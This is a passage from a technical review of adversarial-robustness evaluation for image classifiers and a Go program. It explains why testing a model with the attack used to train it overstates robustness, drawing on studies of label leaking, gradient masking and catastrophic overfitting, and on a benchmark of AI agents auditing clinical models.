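
The robustness curves of two of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested cross. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the model trained under L-infinity kept 71.1% robust accuracy, while the model trained under three norms kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the model trained under three norms had higher robust accuracy.

To rank models over all budgets, they introduced a defence optimality index. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the comparison achieved. These distances define a curve called the defence frontier, and a model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. The two models in the example scored 59.5% and 60.4%, which reverses their order at a budget of 0.5.

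Every model's area has the same divisor, so the new index ranks models in the same order as their mean distances do. It avoids an arbitrary budget, but as with any mean, a few very robust images can offset many fragile ones. Someone who cares mainly about small perturbations would still prefer the model with 71.1%.

The norm can change the ranking more than the budget does. One CIFAR-10 model, trained under L1, came first of 20 under L1, third under L0 and L2, and sixteenth under L-infinity.

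### A fixed pool or an adjustable one

A fixed pool makes results comparable and takes the choice of settings away from the people whose defence is under test. Croce and Hein's results strongly support using one, because they found overestimates of robustness even where researchers had tried to follow the published guidelines, and one untuned set of attacks lowered nearly every score. RobustBench also argues that attacks designed for a particular defence take a lot of time and are impossible to standardise.

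The same predictability lets developers design a defence around the fixed attacks, either deliberately or by keeping whatever scores well. A fixed pool also goes out of date, and evaluators can't adjust it to run a quicker or more thorough test. An adjustable pool solves these problems but lets a developer choose a small, weak set of attacks and publish a flattering result. Scionis and colleagues partly prevent this by publishing a reference pool and three set query limits, which in practice makes their benchmark a fixed standard.

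Every evaluation can run all the attacks in a standard pool, plus any others the evaluators think will work against the model, because adding an attack can never raise the minimum accuracy. RobustBench does this by listing both the AutoAttack score and the best known robust accuracy, which is lower when someone has found a stronger attack.

The standard score is fair because every model faced the same attacks, but it is less accurate for unusual defences. The best known figure is closer to each model's true robustness, but ranking by it favours models that nobody has tried hard to break. For example, two models at the top of the CIFAR-10 table score 73.71% and 73.10%. Only the second model's score includes the extra attack on its added operator, so the 0.6-point difference is not enough to decide which is more robust.

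## Why the attack used in training overstates robustness

In adversarial training, the developer optimizes the model's weights to make a particular attack fail. That attack's failure in a test is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the failure of an attack not used in training.

### How training selects for a failing attack

In adversarial training, an attack stands in for the worst perturbation within the budget. If a(θ, x) is the image that the attack makes from x on a model with weights θ, training minimises

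average over (x, y) of L(θ, a(θ, x), y)

In this formula, the weights determine both which image the attack produces and how the model classifies it. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving the decision boundary away from the images, or by making the attack miss adversarial examples that still exist. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes both outcomes for one-step attacks and calls the second a degenerate minimum. It compares this second outcome to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

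Suppose training could produce either of two models. For the first, 50% of images have no adversarial example within the budget, and the training attack misses an existing one on another 5%. For the second, these shares are 40% and 30%. Accuracy under the training attack is therefore 55% for the first model and 70% for the second, so training would tend to favour the second even though it is less robust.

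Low error on training images is misleading for a similar reason. Developers correct for that by testing on new images, but this does not correct for reusing the training attack. If the weights make that attack fail near photographs of cats in general, it will also fail near cat photographs the model has never seen.

Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a model with the attack used to train it is likely to overestimate robustness, even when people consider that attack the strongest for the threat model. The attack may well have been the strongest against earlier models, but it probably no longer is once a developer has trained a model to resist it.

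The selection argument shows that the training attack overstates robustness, but not by how much. The size of the error depends on how easily training can make the attack fail without removing the adversarial examples. In the early experiments, this was very easy with one-step attacks.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, on batches in which half the images were one-step adversarial examples. They compared FGSM with a one-step attack that moves towards the class the model considers least likely. The table gives accuracy when the training and test attacks were the same, with budgets in brightness levels out of 255:

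| Attack in training and test | No attack | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained model was about 10 percentage points more accurate on images attacked with FGSM than on unchanged images. True robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on unchanged images, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The FGSM result therefore overstated the model's robustness.

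Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and it changes the image in a simple, predictable way. The researchers think the model learned to recognise this change and infer the label from it. Their evidence is that the effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, and when it took several steps, which makes the perturbation less predictable.

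Label leaking also occurred in Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier FGSM-trained network for MNIST digits, but it affected at most 79 of 10,000 test images. Nobody noticed it at the time because the attack caused far more errors than that.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) casts some doubt on this explanation. It reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to the correct labels. In some of the trained models, a small step in the attack's direction lowered the loss, which would make an image easier to classify even without a hidden label. Hidden labels and lowered loss may both contribute, and either one makes the training attack useless as a test.

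Kurakin and colleagues recommended testing with one-step attacks that don't use the correct label. This prevents accuracy from rising under attack, but it still overestimates robustness. In another of their experiments, a model trained with the least-likely-class attack had 73.9% accuracy under that attack at a budget of 16 levels. A version of the attack with 20 small steps reduced accuracy to 1.5%, barely above the 0.7% of a model without adversarial training.

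### How one-step training masks gradients

Tramèr and colleagues took Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network and investigated why the one-step attack failed on it. They used a budget of 16/256 and 10,000 test images. The table gives error rates, so higher figures mean a stronger attack:

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
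| One step (the training attack) | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on a different network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The one-step attack worked much better on the ordinary network when it used that network's own gradient than when it used another network's, but on the adversarially trained network it worked better with another network's gradient. An attacker who knew nothing about the trained model's weights would therefore have caused more errors than one who used the training attack with full access to them.

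The random-step attack uses half the budget to change every pixel randomly, then computes the gradient at the new point and uses the other half for a gradient step. It computes only one gradient but more than doubled the error rate on the trained network. It even caused more errors than the attack with two gradient steps, so a random first step worked better than one based on the gradient at the original image.

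The gradients were larger on average in the trained network than in the ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10), so they had not vanished, and rescaling the model's scores would not have helped the attack. The problem was their direction, since the average cosine similarity between one-step and many-step perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the trained one. The trained network's loss curved sharply right next to each image, so a gradient computed there gave little information about the rest of the permitted region.

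The one-step examples computed on the trained network were also weak against other models. The ordinary Inception v3 misclassified 36.4% of them, compared with 42.1% and 43.8% of the examples from two undefended networks. Training had therefore made the attack produce weaker examples, which does not show that the model resists strong ones.

Adding the random step to training did not solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on random-step FGSM examples and measured more than 90% accuracy under that attack. PGD with 20 steps reduced accuracy to 18.0%.

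### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training is attractive because multi-step training takes several times as much computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it can work after all, and that small changes in the attack decide whether it does. They trained CIFAR-10 models at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

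| FGSM attack in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| From the original image, step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| From a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| From a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| From a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In the two failed runs, the attack moved nearly every pixel by the full budget. Wong and colleagues think the models overfitted to this narrow set of perturbations because the models were never trained on smaller changes. They named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training images and badly on new ones, accuracy under PGD falls to zero on the training images as well.

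A model can lose robustness to PGD without any drop in accuracy under the attack used in training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 in which PGD accuracy suddenly dropped around epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while FGSM accuracy jumped on both training and test images. A developer who tracked only FGSM accuracy would have thought the model was improving. The same collapse occurred in training with a one-step version of DeepFool, so it isn't specific to FGSM.

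A random start does not reliably prevent this collapse. In the longer training runs in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), models trained with Wong and colleagues' method still collapsed after about epoch 70. The fastest models in Wong and colleagues' 2020 paper had trained for only 15 epochs.

Training with a weak attack can still produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues used an exact solver to measure the true robust accuracy of two small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1. The network trained with random-start FGSM had 97.53% accuracy under PGD and a true robust accuracy of 96.8%. The network trained with PGD had 97.66% and 96.7%. For an evaluator, the choice of test attack therefore matters more than the choice of training attack.

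### What recent work found about the collapse

By 2026, researchers had proposed many remedies for catastrophic overfitting, which *SORA* groups by strategy, including adding noise and adapting the step size during training. Other studies have looked for the cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed model had almost completely lost the features that help a network recognise more than one class. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen output. It treats the FGSM perturbation as a trigger, which resembles Kurakin and colleagues' explanation of label leaking.

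The most detailed measurements come from Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. In one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 10 steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch, while the model still resisted the training attack. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between the last healthy checkpoint and the first collapsed one:

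- Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%.
- Accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73% to 80%.
- The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones destroyed 69% to 77% of the model's robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole line. This is direct evidence for the selection argument. The training loss was nearly the same for the robust and collapsed weights, so minimizing it did not push the model back to the robust ones.

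A weak multi-step attack was also misleading. Accuracy under PGD with only three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% as the model collapsed, so an evaluator who replaced FGSM with this attack would still have overestimated robustness.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under 10-step PGD falls by more than 8 points. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with this rule collapsed, compared with two of four without it, but four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. One failed run kept a high PGD score on the validation images while its robustness on the test images disappeared. Pan's protocol selects the final weights by that PGD score, so 10-step PGD influences the final model even though the model never trained on its examples.

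### Overfitting to PGD

PGD can also overstate robustness when it is used for both training and testing, although it is much more reliable than one-step attacks. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found a case of this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, while trying to train MNIST models at larger L-infinity budgets than usual. Training from random weights failed, so they started from a model that was already robust at a budget of 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs at a larger budget, using PGD with a step size of 0.05.

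At a budget of 0.5, the model appeared to keep 80% accuracy. True robust accuracy was at most about 10%, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image solid grey. Shaeiri and colleagues changed the attack in two ways:

| Test attack at a budget of 0.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as in training | 80% |
| PGD with steps of 0.01, 1,000 steps | 30% |
| PGD with the gradient itself instead of its sign, 2,000 steps | 14–20% |

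All three attacks are forms of PGD with the same norm and budget. Using more, smaller steps lowered the model's accuracy by 50 points, so its robustness was largely specific to the attack settings used in training. Even the strongest version probably overestimates robust accuracy by several points.

They then repeated the training with a stronger PGD attack, using 200 steps of size 0.005. Accuracy under the training attack was now 30%, so the stronger attack had made it harder for the model to appear robust. The earlier, weaker PGD attack also worked on the new model.

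By contrast, the model trained at a budget of 0.4 had an accuracy of about 90%, and none of the PGD settings that Shaeiri and colleagues tried lowered it significantly. Testing a model with the attack used to train it makes an overestimate of robustness more likely, but the size of the error has to be measured for each model.

A PGD-trained model can also resist PGD for a reason unrelated to misleading gradients. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that some failed attacks had raised the loss as much as successful ones. In the failed attacks that raised the loss most, the model had spread its confidence over several wrong classes, so none of them overtook the correct one.

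This can happen because PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose that a model has three classes and the attack can reach two points:

| Probability of the correct class | Probabilities of the wrong classes | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |
| 0.45 | 0.50 and 0.05 | 0.80 | Wrong |

The loss used in training can be higher at a point the model still classifies correctly than at one it misclassifies. Maximising that loss with PGD then leads to the correctly classified point, while maximising the margin loss would lead to the misclassified one. Testing a PGD-trained model with the training loss can therefore overstate its robustness, even when PGD maximises that loss perfectly.

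### How much do PGD-trained models lose under stronger attacks?

The MNIST model at a budget of 0.5 is arguably an extreme case, and ordinary PGD-trained models may lose only a few points under stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best-known example, had 50.0% accuracy under the 7-step PGD used in training, 45.8% under 20-step PGD and 44.04% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack's result is 1.8 points below the 20-step figure, which Wong and colleagues quote as the network's claimed robustness, and 3.0 points below the 47.04% that Croce and Hein list as the reported figure. Either drop supports the objection, but Mądry and colleagues had already tested the network with a stronger version of their training attack. The 7-step attack used in training would have overstated robust accuracy by about 6 points.

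AutoAttack's result is also an upper bound on robustness, and the two versions of PGD in its pool closely resemble the training attack, so the true overestimate could be larger than 6 points. The overestimate is still small compared with the failures of one-step training, and it is reasonable to treat PGD-trained models as much more robust than models without adversarial training.

Small errors matter when evaluators compare robust models, especially because the error varies between models. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, measured the difference between accuracy under 10-step PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack. They ranked the training images by how consistently a model classified them correctly under attack during training. Removing the least consistent images made the difference much smaller, while removing the same number at random left it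 largely unchanged.

Models trained on all the images often looked more robust under PGD than models trained on the reduced set, but under AutoAttack they did about as well or worse. An evaluator who relied on PGD could therefore have chosen the wrong training set, and subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would not have corrected the error.

### What a reused attack does to a comparison

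Including the training attack in an attack pool cannot raise a model's estimate, but it can make a comparison between two models unfair.

Suppose that models A and B both have a true minimal distance of 0.8 on some input. An evaluator runs FGSM and the attack that A's developer used in training:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True minimal distance | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| FGSM | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A's training attack | 1.6 | 0.9 |
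| Smallest for each model | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Model A seems two thirds more robust than B, although they are equally robust. The attack worked properly on B and gave an estimate close to the truth. On A it did worse than FGSM, because A's developer had chosen weights that resist it, so A was in effect tested only with FGSM.

Dropping the attack would make the two models' estimates equal again, but both would be 1.5, nearly twice the true distance. It is better to keep the attack and add one that works equally well on A. For instance, if a label-only attack found a distance of 0.9 on A, the two estimates would be equal and much more accurate.

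Tramèr and colleagues' results contain a real example. They developed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its training examples from other networks with fixed weights. The new model's weights cannot affect the quality of those examples. The table compares this method with ordinary one-step training for Inception v3, giving error rates at a budget of 16/256:

| Attack | One-step training | Ensemble training with three other networks |
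|---|---|---|
| One step, using the model's own gradient | 26.6% | 43.3% |
| Strongest of 20 attacks transferred from other networks | 40.8% | 33.4% |

Ensemble training made the model look much worse under the one-step attack but better under transferred attacks. The highest error rate in each column is 40.8% for one-step training and 43.3% for ensemble training, so the ensemble model still looks worse. As in the example of A and B, this happens because the one-step attack works only on the ensemble model. The apparent difference disappears under the random-step attack, which produces an error rate of 64.8% on the one-step model and, according to Tramèr and colleagues, a similar rate on the ensemble models.

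Rankings can also change when the test attack is merely similar to the one used to choose the final weights. Pan compared the weight-resetting method with LIET, another fast training method, on CIFAR-10, using 10-step PGD to choose the final weights for both. LIET led 55.97% to 54.63% under 50-step PGD, but Pan's method led 50.45% to 49.99% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack difference is less than half a point, so the safest conclusion is that the two methods are about equally robust and PGD exaggerated LIET's lead.

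### Changing the attack without changing the claim

A test of a robustness claim should use a different attack from the one used in training, but the same norm and budget as the claim. An adversarial example within that budget, whichever attack found it, refutes the claim for the original input.

Attack overfitting differs from norm overfitting. In attack overfitting, adversarial examples exist within the claimed budget, but the training attack misses them. In norm overfitting, the model really is robust in the norm used for training but not in others. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained only under L-infinity, shows norm overfitting. In Schott and colleagues' evaluation, its median L2 distance to an adversarial example was 1.4, little more than an undefended network's.

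Models can overfit to a perturbation budget in the same way. Kurakin and colleagues found that training at one fixed budget made a network robust only to perturbations of that size, so they drew a new budget at random for each image. In Shaeiri and colleagues' tests, an MNIST model trained at a budget of 0.3 had 91% accuracy at 0.3 and 15% at 0.4.

Xia and colleagues make a similar distinction by dividing the error of a robustness estimate into three parts:

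- **The set of perturbations.** A norm and budget leave out many changes that a person would not notice, such as a slight rotation.
- **The loss.** The attack maximises a loss such as cross-entropy, which can rise without changing the label.
- **The search.** The attack may not find the highest loss within the budget.

Attack overfitting increases the errors from the loss and the search, and a better attack can reduce both without changing the threat model. Norm overfitting is part of the error from the set of perturbations. An evaluator can measure it by testing in other norms, but should report those results separately because they concern robustness outside the claimed threat model.

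### A 2026 benchmark for AI auditors

Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, built a benchmark to test whether AI agents can audit medical prediction models. An agent receives a trained model, patient data and written instructions. It has to write and run the code for four tests, then combine the results into a Security Posture Score from 0 to 100:

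score = 100 × (0.35 × FGSM + 0.25 × membership + 0.20 × calibration + 0.20 × boundary)

The FGSM part measures how much the attack harms the model's ranking of patients by risk, where 1 means no harm. The membership part measures how hard it is to tell from the model whether a patient's record was in its training data. The calibration part compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. The boundary part counts the steps needed to change the model's prediction.

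There are three models for each of two datasets, one on breast cancer diagnosis and one on deaths in intensive care. One model is an undefended logistic regression, and another is a random forest with a correction for calibration. The third is a "hardened" model, a set of decision trees whose training data included FGSM perturbations. FGSM therefore appears in both the hardened model's training and the largest part of its score. The last column below subtracts the FGSM part, leaving a maximum of 65 points:

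| Dataset and model | FGSM part | Total score | Score without FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, undefended | 0.004 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.521 | 71.2 | 53.0 |
| Breast cancer, hardened | 1.000 | 90.4 | 55.4 |
| Intensive care, undefended | 0.767 | 55.6 | 28.8 |
| Intensive care, random forest | 0.324 | 59.6 | 48.3 |
| Intensive care, hardened | 1.000 | 77.7 | 42.7 |

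The hardened model has the highest total on both datasets. Without the FGSM part, it does not have the highest total on either, and on the breast cancer data it scores slightly lower than the undefended model. A total of 80 or more is rated "production", and the hardened breast cancer model would fall below 80 if a stronger attack reduced its FGSM part to less than about 0.70.

A perfect FGSM score is especially hard to interpret here because decision trees have no useful gradients, so the test computes gradients on a substitute, a logistic regression fitted to 30% of the training data. Eniolade acknowledges that the score could mean either that the hardened models are robust or that the substitute gave the attack poor directions. Eniolade suggests reporting how well the substitute predicts unchanged data, which would help to reveal a poor substitute. But even with a good substitute, the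 model would still be tested on the same kind of attack it was trained against.

The other three parts do little to correct this. Membership and calibration matter in medicine, but they measure different properties. They limit FGSM's share of the total to 35% but provide no evidence about adversarial examples.

The boundary test is more relevant. It needs only the model's predictions, so a poor substitute model cannot affect it, but it is much weaker than the Boundary Attack that inspired it. It starts from 50 test patients and moves from each towards the nearest patient of the opposite class, taking up to 100 steps in a fixed direction, although the boundary may be much closer in another direction. On the breast cancer data, the undefended model scored 0.974 on this test, even though FGSM had destroyed almost all of its ability to rank patients. The hardened model scored 0.999, so the test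 barely separated a model that was easy to attack from one that had seemed immune.

Eniolade's benchmark measures whether agents can follow an audit specification, as intended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 earned full marks in all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o did so in 11 of 18. But full marks require each part to be within 0.10 of a reference value. An agent would therefore lose marks if it replaced FGSM with a stronger attack, found a weakness in a hardened model, and correctly reported 0.6 instead of 1.0.

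## When the training adversary is itself a learned model

FGSM and PGD compute each perturbation from the classifier's gradient at the image under attack. A perturbation generator is a neural network trained to output a perturbation for a given image in one forward pass, without querying the classifier. Some developers train a generator alongside the classifier and use it as the training adversary.

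Such a generator produces training examples with little compute. Reusing it to test the finished classifier is riskier than reusing PGD, however, because the generator's weights are fixed after training, while PGD computes new gradients for whatever model it attacks.

### How joint training works

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, train both networks on a single objective. With θ for the classifier's weights, φ for the generator's weights and G for the generator, it is

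min over θ, max over φ of [ Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σ L(θ, xᵢ + ε · G(φ, xᵢ), yᵢ) ]

The first sum is the classifier's loss on unchanged images, and the second is its loss on perturbed ones. Wang and Yu set λ to 1, which gives the two sums equal weight. The generator's last layer keeps every output between −1 and 1, so multiplying by ε keeps the perturbation within the L-infinity budget.

One training round on a small batch of images works as follows:

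1. The generator produces a perturbation for each image.
2. With the classifier fixed, the generator's weights take a gradient step that raises the loss. This happens five times on the same batch.
3. With the generator fixed, the classifier's weights take one step that lowers the loss on the unchanged and perturbed images.

Wang and Yu added the extra generator steps because the classifier otherwise overpowered the generator. Without the extra steps, training settled at a point where the generator seemed unable to improve, although more gradient steps would have made it stronger.

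They also added a penalty to the classifier's loss, proportional to the squared length of the generator's gradient. The penalty prevents the two networks from undoing each other's progress, but it also favours classifier weights that leave the generator little gradient to follow. A generator that has stopped improving is therefore weak evidence that no better one exists.

### Why the final generator is a poor test

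The final generator learned from earlier versions of the classifier, and an attack can quickly go out of date when the classifier is retrained. Hamm and Mehra (2017) showed this in *Machine vs Machine*, using FGSM on MNIST. With a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, FGSM raised a classifier's error rate from 2.6% to 98.3%. Retraining the classifier on those examples cut its error rate on them to 1.5%, but new FGSM examples computed against the retrained classifier were again highly effective.

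Hamm and Mehra repeated this cycle for 80 rounds. Each classifier resisted the attack it had just trained on, but not necessarily earlier or later attacks. In joint training, the classifier changes much less between generator updates, but it still changes after the generator has adapted to it.

The generator's architecture also limits which perturbations it can produce. Each output is a permitted perturbation, so for any classifier, the total loss the generator can cause is at most the sum of the highest losses that permitted perturbations can cause on each image. It may fall short of that sum because one set of weights has to produce all the perturbations.

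This limit is especially tight for the generator in *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021). Its input is a random vector, so its perturbation cannot depend on the image. Suppose it attacks the linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. A perturbation that lowers the score can cause positive inputs to be misclassified but moves negative ones further from the boundary, and one that raises the score does the opposite. A single random draw can therefore cause errors in only one class, while FGSM computes the right direction for each input.

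Finally, training favours classifier weights that make this particular generator fail, as it does with any training attack.

### Three replacements

The evaluator freezes the classifier and trains a new generator against it from random weights. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes the usual loop: generate perturbed images for a batch, clip them to the budget, compute the classifier's loss, update only the generator, and repeat until the generator stops improving. The new generator adapts to the final classifier, but if its architecture is similar to that of the generator used in training, it may miss the same adversarial examples.

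An evaluator can even train the generator on the test images. Overfitting to them does no harm, because a perturbation that changes the model's prediction counts no matter how the attacker found it.

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, a well-known generator of this kind. Its training combines three losses. One rewards fooling the target classifier, one penalises perturbations whose L2 length exceeds a limit, and one uses a second network to keep the images realistic. Once trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, against 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for a per-image optimisation attack.

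A generator can also be a strong attack. On Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network, Xiao and colleagues list an accuracy of 88.93% under AdvGAN, 91.69% under the optimisation attack and about 93.7% under PGD. PGD can be stronger than that, since Mądry and colleagues had cut accuracy to 89.3% using 20 restarts, but AdvGAN was still at least as strong.

The evaluator can use a generator or attack developed against a different model in another training run. The tested classifier has not adapted to this attack, but the attack is also not tailored to that classifier. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) tries to overcome this second problem by training a generator jointly with a stand-in classifier. In theory, the generator then works against any classifier from the same family without querying the target.

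PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack optimise separately for each image, so a generator's architecture does not limit them. They can still fail when gradients are misleading, and they can make a comparison unfair if one of the models was trained on PGD. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) reports that, on an artificial dataset of polynomials, the PGD-trained classifier did slightly better under PGD, but the generator-trained one did better under FGSM.

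### What the replacements found on one defence

Baytaş and Deb trained their classifier with the random-vector generator and tested it with several other attacks. Instead of the usual loss, their generator learns to increase the distance, measured by optimal transport, between the classifier's internal representations of perturbed and unchanged images, while the classifier learns to keep that distance small.

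The table gives accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

| Attack on the generator-trained classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17% | 76.32% | 95.50% |
| AdvGAN trained against an undefended model | 85.08% | 52.19% | 95.72% |
| AdvGAN trained against a PGD-trained model | 88.22% | 68.10% | 92.58% |
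| New AdvGAN trained against this classifier | 72.44% | 54.52% | 82.67% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.62% | 45.79% | 53.98% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | 27.54% | 38.25% | 46.33% |

On CIFAR-10, the new generator broke far more images than the transferred ones, but an evaluator who ran no further attacks would still have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 45 points. On CIFAR-100, a generator trained against an undefended model was stronger than the new one, so the new one had missed adversarial examples that its architecture could produce.

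The paper calls its Carlini–Wagner attack an L2 attack, but its results table gives the same limit of 8/255 for every attack. The low figures are valid bounds whether that limit is measured in L2 or L-infinity, because a perturbation with an L2 length of at most 8/255 is also within an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

Baytaş and Deb also compared their CIFAR-10 classifier with a model trained on 7-step PGD:

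| Attack | Generator-trained | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.99% | 62.64% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.02% | 49.67% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.50% | 45.91% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.62% | 45.29% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 20 steps | 41.21% | 46.99% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% |
| New AdvGAN | 72.44% | 84.98% |

The generator-trained classifier leads by 17 points under FGSM but trails by 19 under 100 steps of Carlini–Wagner. Its accuracy was still falling quickly between 20 and 100 steps, so its true robust accuracy is probably well below 27.54%. The method did better on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, where the classifier stayed ahead under the same attack by 15 and 5 points.

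Baytaş and Deb don't report accuracy against the training generator, so the error from reusing it as the test is unknown. Another of their experiments suggests that the generator was not the main source of robustness. When they trained the classifier on the generator's perturbations without the penalty on representation distance, CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 57.50% to 24.55%.

Testing with attacks not used in training helps little if they all fail for the same reason. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, train a generator to create whole images near a classifier's decision boundary, then retrain the classifier on them. The retrained classifier's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 80.9% without an attack, 80.2% under PGD and 80.7% under Carlini–Wagner.

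Such a small drop is a warning sign, since the Carlini–Wagner attack normally breaks nearly every image when allowed a large enough perturbation. Sun and colleagues also measured an average minimal distance of 2.00 for their model and 0.41 for a PGD-trained one. But a defensively distilled model scored 1.84 on the same measure, even though Carlini–Wagner had reduced its accuracy to zero. All their attacks used gradients, so a label-only attack would have been a much better check.

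### Attacking a model with its own earlier versions

An evaluator can also attack a classifier using versions of it saved during training. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, trained networks on FGSM examples and saved the weights after each of 100 epochs. They computed FGSM examples on every saved version and tested the final model on them. Their "worst-case" accuracy is the final model's lowest accuracy on the examples from any one version.

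The final model did much worse on examples from early versions of itself than on its own. This supports Tramèr and colleagues' finding that one-step training can make a model produce weak adversarial examples without making it robust. The test needs no extra training, and an evaluator could run saved generators against the final classifier in the same way.

Vivek and colleagues then changed the training so that some of the examples came from saved versions. The table gives worst-case accuracy at four budgets:

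| Dataset and training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no adversarial training | 38.15% | 20.84% | 12.2% | 9.34% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 87.08% | 79.25% | 56.09% | 22.87% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM with saved versions | 89.46% | 85.89% | 79.28% | 60.81% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 70.04% | 62.34% | 44.04% | 18.58% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM with saved versions | 70.84% | 66.5% | 65.43% | 67.41% |

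The new method appears to gain 23 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the comparison is unfair because the new model's training adversary included FGSM examples from earlier versions, which were a new attack for the ordinary model.

Two figures suggest that the test greatly overestimates the new models' robustness. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rises from 65.43% to 67.41% when the budget doubles, but true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. On CIFAR-10, the 79.28% at 8/255 is higher than the 73.71% that RobustBench's leading model kept under much stronger attacks. Attacking with earlier versions can expose a weakness, but passing the test shows only that a model resisted one-step examples.

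### New opponents for a Go program

The same problem occurs outside image classification. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The adversary is a second program that learns to beat one frozen version of KataGo, called the victim. There is no norm or perturbation budget, so the measure is the share of games the adversary wins. That share depends on the victim's "visits", the amount of search it does before each move.

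Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the victim against the current adversary and training the adversary against the new victim, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the victim's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were against itself. The final victim lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. Three adversaries trained against the frozen final victim did much better:

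| Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of victim's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, from an early version of the original adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New, from the full original adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Last training adversary, trained further | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Last training adversary, trained further | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The victim is already superhuman at 64 visits, so these adversaries beat very strong play. But the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and the one that won 91% also failed when the victim searched more. The nine rounds of training had therefore made the victim harder to beat when it searched enough.

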